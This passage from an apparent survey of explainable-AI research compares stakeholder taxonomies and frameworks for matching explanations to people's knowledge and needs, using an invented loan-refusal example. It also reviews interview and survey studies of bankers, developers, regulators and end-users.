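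*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018) reviews 226 papers and divides eight design goals among three groups. AI novices want to know roughly how a system works, whether to rely on it, whether it is biased and what it does with their data. Data experts, who include data scientists and specialists in fields such as medicine, inspect, tune and select models. AI experts debug models and study how they work.

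Mohseni and colleagues say they separated the groups mainly for convenience, and their treatment of bias shows how the groups overlap. They list reducing bias as a goal for novices, with loan decisions as one example, but say that AI experts pursue it too and that data experts look for bias when they inspect models. All three groups want to know whether a model is biased, but they need different tools to find out. A user's level of expertise is therefore a better guide to how to present an explanation than to what it should be about.

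*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), which draws on interviews with people who work with machine learning in companies, sorts people by their role in that work. Builders develop and test the model and connect it to the company's data. Breakers, who include domain experts, product managers and auditors, check that the model behaves as it should. This category is useful because a business analyst who knows how borrowers behave may spot an absurd weight in the model without knowing much about machine learning. Consumers, such as bank representatives who handle loan requests and explain the results to customers, use the model's outputs. The customers themselves don't clearly fit any of the three roles, since all the examples of consumers are professionals.

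*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* includes people affected by a model among its audiences, alongside domain experts, managers, regulators and the people who develop the model. It matches these audiences to nine goals. For example, it matches fairness to affected people and regulators, and causality, which concerns whether an input produces an outcome, to domain experts, managers and regulators. Informativeness is the only goal matched to every audience. The matches summarise a literature review, so they show whom researchers had in mind for each goal, which may differ from what those people want. For instance, fairness is not matched to developers, although they are the ones who can change the model's weights.

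Dhar and colleagues describe four groups by their goals and knowledge. Developers have high technical knowledge but little knowledge of the field where the model is used, such as medicine or banking. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, have the opposite. Validators, such as auditors and compliance officers, have moderate knowledge of both, and subjects, such as patients and customers, have little of either.

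The table shows where each scheme would put two of the people in our example. The papers don't classify this pair, so we filled in the last two columns by applying their definitions.

| Scheme | Groups | The refused applicant | The loan officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsett and colleagues | Creators, operators, executors, decision-subjects, data-subjects, examiners | Decision-subject | Operator, and also executor if he can override the system |
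| *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* | Developers and builders, model users, non-experts | Non-expert | Non-expert |
| Mohseni and colleagues | AI novices, data experts, AI experts | AI novice | AI novice or data expert |
| *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* | Builders, breakers, consumers | No clear place | Consumer |
| *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* | Domain experts and model users, affected people, managers, regulators, developers and product owners | Affected person | Domain expert or model user |
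| Dhar and colleagues | Developers, validators, operators, subjects | Subject | Operator |

Papers differ on who counts as an "end user". Ramachandram and colleagues include loan officers and clinicians. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for patients and puts doctors in a separate group of domain experts. A claim that an explanation helps end users could therefore be about professionals or the people they serve.

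### Job titles and "society"

Dhar and colleagues object to relying on job titles because titles can separate people who want the same thing. A developer, a theorist and a data scientist may all want to understand a model better. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) separates developers from theorists, and adds ethicists and users. Its category of users is very broad. If an insurer uses AI to decide whom to cover, the staff who operate the tool, the company's director and the clients are all users. The paper notes that the other three communities write most of the research on explanation, which may be why each has its own category while everyone else is grouped as users.

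*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) describes four perspectives on why people need interpretability: algorithmic, business, scientific and social. Dhar and colleagues also criticize this scheme for grouping enterprises with end-users, even though their interests can differ, and for creating a vague class called "society" that could include everybody.

The complaint about enterprises is a little unfair, because Calderon and Reichart were sorting reasons for interpretability, and under the business heading they discuss regulators, businesses and end-users separately. The criticism of "society" is stronger, since a designer can't test whether society understands a refusal letter. But Dhar and colleagues' validators are also a mixed group, including advocacy groups as well as auditors and compliance officers. A compliance officer can open the lender's files, while a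 campaigner may have only a few letters from refused applicants.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, writing about large language models, group a system's owner with regulators and auditors because all of them care about compliance. In lending this would be a serious mistake, because the lender wants to show that it complied while the supervisor wants to find out whether it did. A supervisor that received only the explanations that suited the lender could miss problems.

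### From a role to a method

Researchers only partly agree on which explanation suits each role, so role alone may not determine what someone needs. Davis and colleagues and Dhar and colleagues both recommend counterfactuals for the people whom decisions affect. Researchers agree less about LIME and SHAP. Tomsett and colleagues suggest LIME for operators, and Davis and colleagues use both methods for loan companies, but Dhar and colleagues list them as best suited to developers and validators.

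Dhar and colleagues depart from their own list in a worked example about a hospital, where they choose SHAP for a clinician, who is an operator. They argue that a ranked bar chart would make the results readable even if the clinician doesn't know how SHAP works. The choice is sensible, and they do call their matches starting points, but it means that format and situation can matter more than role.

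Calderon and Reichart retrieved more than 14,000 papers to see which methods people use in practice. A language model picked out and labeled about 2,000 relevant ones, and its agreement with human experts was over 90%. Papers from outside natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, rarely explained a model's internal components and often used SHAP or LIME. This supports the idea that developers and other people want different things. However, the other people in this study were researchers who publish papers, not loan officers or customers, and Calderon and Reichart suggest that SHAP and LIME are popular because their software is easy to use. People may therefore be choosing what is available instead of what they need.

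### Finding the people a design leaves out

Role lists are most useful for checking who has been left out. In Dhar and colleagues' hospital example, a model predicts which heart-failure patients will return within 30 days, and the designers build its explanations for clinicians. By going through the four groups, they would see that nobody has planned anything for the patients. Tomsett and colleagues' list similarly helps designers notice data-subjects, who have no category of their own in any other scheme in the table.

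Longer lists of audiences can include people that shorter ones miss. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a specification from two international standards bodies, separately lists data providers, platform providers and the firms that integrate a system, as well as users, developers, auditors, authorities and the people affected. A lender might buy credit histories from one company and a model from another, and run the model on a third company's computers. If the applicant's credit history shows five clean years when it should show seven, the company that supplied it may be the only one able to explain the error.

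Official role lists can also be incomplete. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) argues that the European Union's AI Act focuses on roles relevant to product safety and deliberately leaves out the will of the people affected, whereas explanation methods designed around stakeholders include their perspectives.

### People who fit more than one role

Nearly all of these papers say that their categories overlap. In another of Tomsett and colleagues' scenarios, someone who plans a route on a phone is the operator, executor and decision-subject at once. Similarly, an applicant for an online loan who types in her own details is both an operator and a decision-subject. She needs some information before any decision is made, such as whether "income" means pay before or after tax. If she enters $32,000 instead of $40,000, she loses 16 points.

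A designer can handle this kind of overlap by giving her what both roles need. Combining roles is riskier when their interests conflict. Dhar and colleagues mention that a developer may act as a validator during an audit, but developers who audit their own models have a reason to overlook the faults.

Separate explanations for each role can also make it harder for people to talk to each other. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) notes that people in different roles rarely work in isolation, and recommends explanations that help them communicate. Suppose the officer sees that card utilisation lowered the applicant's score by 60 points, while her letter says only that she would have been approved with an income of $60,000. Both statements are true, but if she phones to ask about her income and he tells her that her card use was the main problem, each may think the other has misunderstood.

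Sorting by role is hardest when one role fits two very different people. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about who the executor is when a system advises on medical treatment. The doctor chooses which options to offer and bears responsibility for them, but the patient, or a parent or guardian, makes the final decision. If both are executors, sorting by role assigns them the same kind of explanation, although the doctor has years of medical training and the patient may have none. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) use doctors and patients to argue that role categories merge what a person knows with what that person needs. The same difficulty arises with two refused loan applicants if one of them used to design credit scores.

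## Separating what people know from what they need

Suppose the former credit-score designer and another refused applicant have identical files, each scoring 560. Tomsett and colleagues' list of roles classes both as decision-subjects, so it gives no reason to explain the refusal to them differently. A scale of expertise would distinguish them, but it would group the former designer with the lender's engineers, who want to improve the model, even though she only wants the loan. Suresh and colleagues avoid both problems by describing what each person knows separately from what they need.

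### The case against roles and expertise scales

Suresh and colleagues argue that role lists present creators as people who know machine learning well and therefore want to inspect single cases and inputs. But an auditor may want to inspect the same cases while knowing much less about machine learning. Role lists also make roles look fixed, although needs change with experience. A loan officer may want to know what the score means in his first week, and a year later may only want a warning about unusual files.

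Expertise scales place people on a single line from novice to expert, mostly by what they have learned through study. Suresh and colleagues object that this leaves out what people learn from lived experience, and add that knowledge carries over between fields. They cite research in which medical practitioners asked for an introduction to AI but already knew from other clinical technology that its outputs would sometimes be wrong. A loan officer who has spent twenty years finding mistakes in credit files may be just as cautious about a model he doesn't understand.

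Researchers who derive needs from stakeholder categories can also overlook needs that many categories share. Suresh and colleagues reviewed earlier papers and found that developers, data experts, operators and the people affected by decisions all wanted to know whether a model was biased. They inferred this overlap from the literature, and a 2026 survey, discussed in the next section, tests it with people.

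### Three kinds of knowledge in three contexts

Suresh and colleagues divide knowledge into three types, adapted from research on expertise. Formal knowledge consists of theories that people learn through long education. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply theories, usually with tools, and comes from practice. Personal knowledge comes from someone's own life, including their values, and is hard to write down.

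Each type can concern machine learning, the data domain or the milieu. The data domain is the field the model's data and decisions belong to, in this case lending. The milieu is everything around the decision, from the bank branch to the history of the society it operates in. That history includes redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to whole neighbourhoods, usually because of their residents' race. The lending examples in the table are invented.

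| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training | Using ready-made models and software | Tricks for choosing a model's settings |
| Data domain | Theories of credit risk | Reading a credit file | Remembering why one missed a payment |
| Milieu | Social theories about redlining | Familiarity with everyday AI, such as voice assistants | Growing up in a district that banks avoided |

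The former designer has formal and instrumental knowledge of lending, and perhaps of machine learning. The other applicant may have only the kinds of knowledge in the right-hand column, but these include facts about her finances and neighbourhood that the lender's engineers don't know. Suresh and colleagues give personal knowledge the same standing as formal and instrumental knowledge. They suggest that designers use it, for instance by showing people past cases in which they can recognise themselves, and involve these people in the design.

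### Goals, objectives and tasks

Needs come at three levels. At the top are two goals, understanding the model and trusting it. Suresh and colleagues included them because they underlie almost everything they read, but consider them too broad for anyone to achieve directly. Below them are seven objectives:

- debug or improve the model
- make sure it complies with standards or regulations
- work out how to act on its output
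- justify actions that its output influenced
- understand how one's own data are being used
- learn about a field
- contest a decision

The bottom level consists of five tasks, which people can do immediately. The table lists the objectives that Suresh and colleagues connect with each task, along with an invented lending example.

| Task | Objectives it can serve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assess whether a prediction is reliable | Acting on the output, contesting a decision | The officer checks whether a score rests on an old salary |
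| Detect mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour | Debugging, compliance, acting on the output, contesting a decision | Someone finds a penalty for living in one district |
| Understand what information the model uses | Justifying actions, understanding data use | The applicant learns that the lender uses her postcode |
| Understand how factors influence the output | Compliance, learning about a field | The supervisor finds out how much card utilisation matters |
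| Understand the model's strengths and limitations | Debugging, acting on the output | The officer learns that scores are unreliable for self-employed people |

One task can serve several objectives, and one objective can require several tasks. For example, a developer who wants to improve a model might assess many individual predictions to find its weaknesses. The links in the table are only examples. Suresh and colleagues don't link the influence of factors to contesting a decision, although an applicant who disputes a refusal would surely want to know which factors led to it.

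In this scheme, explanation methods such as counterfactuals are ways of carrying out a task, not tasks themselves. Whether a method is suitable depends on the person's knowledge, objective and situation.

### Coding the officer, the applicant and the supervisor

Suresh and colleagues' definitions can be tried out on three people from the running example.

| | Loan officer | Refused applicant | Supervisor |
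|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Instrumental and personal knowledge of lending | Personal knowledge of her finances and neighbourhood | Formal knowledge of credit risk and of discrimination in lending |
| Objectives | Decide how to use the score, justify the decision | Contest the refusal, find out how the lender uses her data | Check that the lender complies with the rules |
| Main tasks | Assess the prediction's reliability, understand the model's limitations | Detect discriminatory behaviour, understand what information the model uses | Detect discriminatory behaviour, understand how factors influence scores |

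Suppose the lender has added postcode to its formula, as in an earlier example, and takes 30 points off everyone in the applicant's district, lowering her score from 560 to 530. She and the supervisor share the task of detecting this penalty, but she wants to contest her refusal and the supervisor wants to check compliance.

They therefore need different evidence. The applicant has to know whether the penalty changed her own result. It didn't, because 560 is also below the pass mark of 600. The supervisor has to know how many residents the lender refused because of their address, which means counting those who would have scored from 600 to 629 without the penalty. The applicant needs only an explanation of her own score, while the supervisor needs data on everyone in the district. Her complaint could fail on her own facts and still lead the supervisor to a fault.

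The loan officer might carry out the same task for yet another objective, which is to decide how far to rely on the score.

### Whose knowledge the literature leaves out

Suresh and colleagues applied their categories to 58 papers on interpretability and its users to test whether the categories covered existing research. At least two of the researchers coded each paper, and they discussed disagreements until they agreed. The table shows how many papers described people with each kind of knowledge. A paper could count in several cells.

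| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 15 | 23 | 2 |
| Data domain | 19 | 17 | 12 |
| Milieu | 4 | 10 | 13 |

Technical and professional knowledge dominates the literature. Suresh and colleagues draw particular attention to the four papers on people with formal knowledge of the milieu, such as ethicists, because these people may best understand the society in which a model operates. Loan applicants appear among the 13 papers on personal knowledge of the milieu, but the literature mostly overlooks people who study how lending has treated whole communities. Personal knowledge of machine learning has the lowest count, but this is probably less worrying because experienced developers appear under the other two types of machine learning knowledge.

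The papers also covered objectives unevenly. Debugging a model and justifying actions each appeared in 21 papers, compliance in 17, contesting a decision in seven and understanding how one's data are used in six. Papers on the last two mostly made a legal case for meeting these needs rather than developing methods to do so. So the objectives that matter most to our applicant were among those that had received the least technical work.

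These counts describe a selected set of papers. Suresh and colleagues found them through keyword searches, citations and earlier surveys, and left out papers that presented a new technique without discussing its users. Including those would probably have made the neglect look worse. Every category appeared in more than one paper, but a few needs didn't fit any category, such as persuading the user. Suresh and colleagues left persuasion out because it is an aim that a company imposes on people, not one of their own. The categories can therefore describe most of what researchers write about, but the exercise didn't test whether designers who use them give people better explanations.

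### Is a loan explanation incomplete without redlining?

Suresh and colleagues would call an explanation in lending incomplete unless it covered how disparities in the data arose, for example through redlining or because people with criminal records struggle to find work. An explanation in the machine-learning context would describe the model's components, and one in the data domain might add what the training records contain and how they could bias the output, but neither would cover that history.

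This goes too far as a claim about every explanation, because the formula's weights and the postcode penalty fully explain the applicant's score of 530. It also fits poorly with the rest of the framework, in which people bring their own knowledge. An applicant whose grandparents couldn't get a mortgage in the same district may know this history better than the lender does, while someone new to the city might take "−30" beside a postcode for a harmless statistic.

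The claim is stronger when the model contains no such penalty. Suppose the lender drops postcode from the formula, but people in the district still have higher card balances because their parents could not buy homes and had little wealth to pass on. An attribution of −60 for card utilisation would be accurate, and nobody would find discrimination by reading the formula. The history would explain the applicant's inputs but not how the model used them. People therefore need a wider account of lending, which includes this history, to judge whether a lender should use the formula at all.

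Suresh and colleagues are also concerned about counterfactual explanations. They imagine a mortgage applicant in a redlined neighbourhood who learns that she would have got the loan if her income had been $3,000 higher. Such an explanation puts the burden on her to change, when the lender may be at fault. They prefer explanations that alert people to possible discrimination.

The invented formula shows how this can happen. With the penalty, our applicant is 70 points short, so the lender could truthfully tell her by letter that she would have qualified with utilisation of about 33%. Someone with the same finances just outside the district is 40 points short and would be told 53%. Neither letter mentions postcode, so the two would discover the penalty only by comparing letters. But a counterfactual that changes only the postcode can also expose the penalty, by showing that she would have scored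 560 just outside the district. Suresh and colleagues name counterfactuals as one possible way to detect discrimination.

### From desiderata to explanation methods

In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) draw a distinction that helps settle the redlining question. They use "desiderata" for everything people want from a system, including their interests, expectations and demands. A desideratum such as fairness has a substantial side, whether the system is fair, and an epistemic side, whether a person can tell. An explanation that reveals the postcode penalty helps with the epistemic side, but only a change to the formula makes the lender fairer. The history of redlining also helps with the epistemic side, because people can use it to judge whether the penalty is unjust.

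*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) similarly warns that developers who confuse fairness with explanation may try to fix a biased model by redesigning its explanations. Fairness is a property of the system, and explanations are tools for checking it.

In Langer and colleagues' model, an explanation method provides information, the information helps a person understand the system, and that understanding affects how far the person's desiderata are satisfied. Context influences the last two steps. For example, a rushed applicant may understand less of the same letter, while an applicant who has just lost her job may understand it perfectly but still be unable to act on it.

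The chain helps researchers find out why an explanation failed. If our applicant receives an attribution and is refused again next year, the method may have produced false information about the model, or the information may have been correct but she misread the −20 beside income as meaning that an average salary would be enough. A more accurate method would solve only the first problem. Researchers can find out which problem occurred by testing her understanding separately, for instance with forward simulation.

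Langer and colleagues separate knowledge from need less thoroughly than Suresh and colleagues do. They sort people into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Loan officers, for example, are users, and loan applicants are affected parties. They then assign desiderata to these classes, such as fairness to affected parties and regulators. Where the literature did not say who held a desideratum, they relied on "mostly common-sense" mappings. They do note that novices and experts in the same class may want different things.

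They also found little evidence for the links in their chain. Most of the more than 100 publications they reviewed only asserted that explanations could help to satisfy a desideratum. Only 3 of the 34 listed under fairness had investigated this empirically, and none of the 35 listed under legal compliance had. Langer and colleagues add that some desiderata may not deserve to be satisfied, such as a wish for details that would help people game a recruitment test.

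### Turning the schemes into procedures

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to give designers steps to follow. Dhar and colleagues begin by asking who needs the explanation, using their four groups. They then ask what to explain, which means choosing between one decision and the whole model, and between the effects of the inputs and the model's internal workings. The choice also depends on how much access to the model a method requires and how much computation it takes. Finally, they ask how to deliver the result, whether as numbers, a picture, text or an interactive tool. For our applicant, the answers would point towards a plain-language explanation of one decision that needs no access to the model's internals, such as a counterfactual.

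These steps narrow the options but leave room for error. In the hospital example from the previous section, Dhar and colleagues chose SHAP even though the hospital needed a method that uses little computing power. Elsewhere they warn that a common version of SHAP often runs the model hundreds of times. Faster versions exist for some types of model, but Dhar and colleagues don't say which version they meant. Their first step also brings back the problem with roles, because it assigns each group a fixed level of knowledge, and the level for customers is wrong for the former credit-score designer. They accept that people within a group vary and say that their process still needs testing in practice.

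*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* sets out a three-step procedure, mainly for researchers. Experts first choose a final aim and map what it depends on. In an example about compulsory audits, the aims are legal compliance and informed consent. These depend on properties of the system such as fairness, which auditors can check only if they can obtain and understand explanations. The experts then ask whether each item on the map has a clear definition, a formal statement, a working algorithm and a way to measure success. Bias detection meets these criteria fairly well, but researchers have hardly explored how explanations could show that a system protects privacy. Finally, the experts turn the gaps into research tasks, so a lender would get a list of unsolved problems, not a method to use. The authors acknowledge that the maps rely on judgement and that other experts could draw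 them differently.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) note in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* that different people question the same model at different times. If each question leads to a separate analysis, the answers may contradict one another. They propose maintaining one record of the model's behaviour, with a readable set of rules that must match every output observed so far. Suppose the rules for our lender include "refuse anyone with utilisation above 70% and income below $50,000", which matches the applicant's refusal. Then someone with utilisation of 80%, an income of $45,000 and 12 clean years scores 710, and the lender approves the loan. The maintainers now have to correct the rule, perhaps by limiting it to people with fewer than ten clean years, and document the change.

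The developer, the officer and the applicant could all query this record and receive answers suited to them, and an auditor could check how the record had changed. Müller and colleagues built a working example for a neural network that classifies tabular data. The rules are not guaranteed to hold for cases that nobody has observed, so they could still mislead an applicant with an unusual file. Müller and colleagues also assume that the model stays the same. A lender that retrains its model every year would presumably need a new record each time, though the old ones could help an ombudsman investigate past decisions.

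Zhong separates need from knowledge most strictly. His General Framework for Generating Explanations, or GFGE, takes a question, an audience and a context as inputs. The analyst interprets the data, the model and the output, carries out any post-hoc analysis, and finally selects and words the results. The audience affects only this last step. If our two applicants both ask what they could change, the analyst gathers the same evidence for both but presents it differently. Either applicant would have to ask another question to get different evidence.

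The analyst also records the source, assumptions and limitations of each claim, and notes what is missing. For example, a search may show that utilisation of 53% would have been enough, but not whether the applicant can afford to pay down her card. GFGE doesn't specify which search method to use, and Zhong says that fitting a method into the framework does not make the method's explanation accurate or understandable. He tried the framework on three more methods, but he coded them himself and did not run a user study.

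### Does a finer vocabulary select a method?

A data scientist could describe our applicant's knowledge, objective and task precisely and still not know whether to send her an attribution or a counterfactual. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues, 2021) makes this objection to the whole literature, including the work of Suresh and colleagues and of Langer and colleagues. People describe their needs in terms of their work and lives, whereas the properties of methods are technical. A need may depend on several apparently unrelated properties, any of which may also affect other needs.

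Vermeire and colleagues' own solution uses two sets of cards. Researchers describe each method on one card, including what it requires, what it produces and how it works. A data scientist uses a questionnaire to fill in another card about a particular person's needs and constraints. Vermeire and colleagues saw no general rule for matching methods to people that would work across cases, so they left the matching to an expert, who should document the reasons for each choice. They had not yet tested the matching when they published.

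Suresh and colleagues anticipated the complaint that their framework did not address design. They replied that designers can use what a person knows to choose the form of an explanation. Someone who reasons mainly from experience may do better with examples, while someone with formal training may prefer an analytical account. This advice helps more with presentation than with the choice of method.

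A precisely stated task can rule methods out. If the applicant wants to know whether her postcode counted against her, she cannot find out from a counterfactual that changes only her finances. An attribution might show it, depending on the baseline. Compared with an average applicant from outside the district, her postcode has a share of −30. Compared with an average resident of the same district, its share is zero, because both people receive the same penalty. "Applicants need attributions" would therefore be poor advice, since the same method can reveal or hide the postcode's effect. The supervisor, who has the same task but access to all the lender's records, could compare the scores of people with similar finances in different districts and might not need an explanation method.

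Several methods may remain after this elimination, and choosing among them takes an experiment. Suresh and colleagues suggest comparing similar methods by task, because people can carry out a task directly and researchers can measure their performance. They also recommend choosing participants by relevant knowledge. Medical students might stand in for doctors, but a study of loan explanations may be misleading if its participants lack the applicants' experience of the circumstances surrounding the decision. A researcher could recruit people from districts with a history of redlining, give them explanations from models with and without a postcode penalty, and count how many detect the penalty with each method. Suresh and colleagues proposed the principles for such an experiment but did not run one.

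## Interviews and surveys: what each group says it needs

Experiments of that kind are slow and expensive, and it is cheaper to ask people what they need from an explanation. The role lists and frameworks in the last two sections are based mostly on their authors' reasoning and on other papers. Interviews and surveys can test whether people in those roles recognise the needs researchers have assigned to them.

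### Explanations that stayed with the engineers

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations, in two groups. The first was around 20 data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. They mostly wanted help with their own work, such as learning why a model did badly on certain cases, which inputs they could drop, and whether new data had drifted from the training data. Those in finance also had to get every model past internal risk and legal teams. Some had customers in mind too, including one company that wanted to give people reasons for its underwriting decisions and another that needed to answer complaints.

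The second group, of about 30 people, described how their organisations already used explanations. Machine-learning engineers were the most common recipients. In five of the eight uses that Bhatt and colleagues summarise, the explanation went to engineers, and in the other three it went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts or content moderators. None went to the person the decision affected. Nobody reported using a global method outside research, which is odd if developers most need a global view.

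One organisation in the study explained credit-risk models for financial institutions. Before a model went live, risk analysts checked SHAP-style attributions to see whether it relied on the same factors as a person would. Customer-support staff could then use the attributions to tell a borrower what share of the decision each input accounted for. Our applicant would hear that her card utilisation accounted for 60% of the decision, since it accounts for 60 of her missing 100 points, but not that she was only 40 points short of a loan or that cutting her utilisation to 53% would have been enough. The organisation did not show customers the attributions themselves, but hoped to do so eventually.

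Interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. Explanations often contradicted what domain experts believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidental pattern, so staff wanted to vet them first. Realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, some methods were too slow, and some could reveal private data. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation took too long, and many of the customers it found were outliers who influenced everybody's premium.

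Experts who vet explanations against their own opinions might blame the explanation method for a fault in the model. If the invented lender's model penalised one postcode, an attribution that revealed the penalty would look wrong to an expert who expected only financial factors. The organisation that worked on credit risk complained that LIME's explanations did not match human intuition, which could have been a problem with LIME or with the models. Bhatt and colleagues do cite separate research that found LIME's results fragile.

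About a third of the second group were executives, about half were researchers or engineers, and the rest were professors. They were well placed to report who received explanations, but not what customers would have wanted. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) described a day-long workshop that tried to build a shared language among academics, industry experts, legal scholars and policymakers. The people who receive decisions were not among these groups either.

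### What bank staff want after a refusal

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* draws on interviews with 22 people from 20 companies. The interviews lasted 52 minutes on average. The researchers started with acquaintances in industry and asked them to suggest others. Most participants were data scientists, and five worked in banking or finance.

One of the five was the head of AI at a bank, responsible for assessing business loans. When the bank refuses a loan, its representative has to justify the refusal to the customer. Representatives also want to grant more loans, so they look for explanations that suggest how to turn a refusal into an approval. Another participant said sales staff were often more curious about the reason than customers were.

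A loan officer may therefore want a counterfactual as much as the applicant does, although some researchers would give him an attribution. His motive could cause trouble because he, like the applicant, has a reason to game the model. For example, he could advise our applicant to move her card debt to a personal loan.

Developers wanted explanations partly to win over their colleagues. One data scientist in finance gave the audit, legal and fair-lending teams charts and information to pass on to their superiors. As those teams came to trust his work, they gave his team more freedom to choose models. For many developers in this study, persuading others to trust a model took priority over understanding it themselves, though Suresh and colleagues did not include persuasion in their list of needs.

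The head of machine learning at an internet company reassured people with guarantees instead. For a model that used students' grades and law-school test scores, she could promise that a higher grade or score would never count against anyone. In her experience, people then felt they understood the model better. Kim and Doshi-Velez had treated such guarantees as an alternative to understanding the system, but a guarantee may also give people a simple, accurate fact about the system.

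These participants built, managed or checked models, and no borrowers took part. Their accounts of what customers want were therefore mostly second-hand.

### Interviews in lending and finance

*Design Principles for Explainable AI in Finance* (Kreiterling, 2025) did include borrowers' views. It analysed 24 interviews with retail users, advisers, developers, risk officers and regulators from nine European countries. The interviews covered lending and buy-now-pay-later platforms and used two scenarios: a change to someone's credit limit and the review of a fraud warning.

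Decisions seemed fairer, and the next steps clearer, when explanations gave the reasons for the specific case. A short text followed by more detailed charts informed people without overloading them. People learned from counterfactuals which factors would change the decision, but raw confidence figures left them uncertain.

The second pattern could serve the two refused applicants despite their different expertise. Both could first read that high card utilisation was the main reason for the refusal, and the former credit-score designer could then open the full table of shares. The lender would not have to work out in advance how much each applicant knows.

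However, the 24 people were split into five groups, so each group had fewer than five members on average, too few to reliably compare groups such as developers and regulators. An explanation can also make a decision seem fairer than it is. A clear letter about card utilisation might satisfy an applicant even though the lender had also taken 30 points off her score because of her postcode.

Finance staff have to weigh explanations against other demands. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 people for 30 to 60 minutes each between April and November 2025. The interviewees, 15 of them men, worked mainly in Europe for banks, AI vendors, consultancies and an electronic-money firm. The researchers asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to explain the order.

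Evite and colleagues published no average ranking because they were more interested in participants' reasons than in the ranks. This was wise, since similar reasons could lead to opposite ranks. For example, one participant ranked compliance first and called it "a given anyhow", while others ranked it low because they took it for granted.

The participants generally treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites for considering a system. Ease of understanding then determined whether colleagues adopted it, and cost and speed limited what was practical. One participant warned that nobody would use a tool that took an hour to respond. Another said that financial-crime investigators had one to three days to clear a case. Both remarks fit Doshi-Velez and Kim's guess that the time available affects which explanation suits a task.

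A developer at one bank showed business colleagues SHAP charts for a credit-scoring model. They could not follow the charts because they were used to regression coefficients, which are weights like those in our invented formula. He rewrote the results by sorting the inputs into linear, inverse and complex relationships. In our formula, income would be linear and card utilisation inverse, but utilisation would be complex if it mattered only above 70%. The colleagues were experienced professionals, so their difficulty came more from the unfamiliar format than from a lack of expertise in lending.

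Another participant, who certifies AI systems, varied the detail according to how far back someone wanted to trace a decision. A customer might hear only that their balance was too low, while a developer or auditor looking at earlier steps would get a more technical account. Some participants used language models to turn attributions into ordinary sentences. One interviewee cautioned that such text may have little to do with the actual input, and recommended constant manual checks.

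Evite and colleagues interviewed no public supervisors or customers, though two participants worked as "internal regulators", one at an AI vendor and the other at the electronic-money firm. Two managers at the same bank said that European authorities do not allow black-box models in decision-making. Their statements are evidence of how bank staff understand the rules, not of what the rules require.

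### Similar ratings from three groups

The largest of these studies is about generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text or images. Smith, Chopra and colleagues surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026 for *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026). The respondents were 250 end-users; 94 builders, who develop AI or put it into products; and 56 policymakers, who work in or advise on AI regulation. The survey was about transparency, which covers a company's data and conduct as well as explanations of its system's outputs.

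Respondents rated the importance of 13 features from 1 to 5. Six were features people might encounter while using a tool: labels on AI-generated content, plain-language explanations, confidence indicators, limits on what the tool is suitable for, sources, and the built-in instructions that guide its answers. The other seven concerned governance, including privacy information, independent audits, facts about the training data, and ways to challenge an answer.

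All three groups considered all 13 features important, with each group's average rating for each feature falling between 3.97 and 4.75. When respondents had to choose the two things that mattered most to them in using AI, every group chose accuracy and privacy most often. This supports Suresh and colleagues' prediction that needs cut across roles.

The groups differed in emphasis. End-users were more likely than the others to choose accuracy, and rated sources more highly. Builders were more likely than end-users to want to understand how a system works. Policymakers put more weight on knowing that AI had produced something, and on audits, training data and the effects on society. These differences are roughly what one would expect from role lists, but they are small compared with how much the groups agreed.

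Some of that agreement probably comes from the rating scale, which let respondents call everything important. When people later had to pick the most useful features for a particular task, only 6% put independent audits in their top three. The shared choice of accuracy and privacy is better evidence, because respondents had to give up other options to make it.

Smith and colleagues also held a focus group with some of the end-users, who said they wanted sources so they could check whether an answer was accurate. They worried about where their data went and who would hold the companies responsible, and an explanation of a single output would not settle those worries.

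### Unequal availability

Respondents also said whether each feature was available in a generative AI tool they had used recently or regularly. Smith and colleagues then calculated the gap between importance and availability. They converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, so an average of 4.2 becomes 80. If half of those who answered "yes" or "no" said the feature was available, the gap is 80 − 50 = 30.

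| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance (0–100) | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Average availability (%) | 46.9 | 65.1 | 60.2 |
| Average gap, main text | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Average gap, note to a chart | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| Gap for confidence indicators | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Know of or have used system cards (%) | 29 | 73 | 68 |
| Current practice reflects their needs very well (%) | 28 | 53 | 49 |

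Smith and colleagues give two slightly different sets of average gaps and don't explain why. Subtracting the availability row from the importance row gives a third set: 35.0, 18.6 and 23.0. The differences may come from the order in which they averaged people and features. In all three sets, end-users have by far the largest gap and builders the smallest.

Answers to a more direct question followed the same pattern. Only 28% of end-users said that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Across the sample, people with larger gaps tended to be less satisfied.

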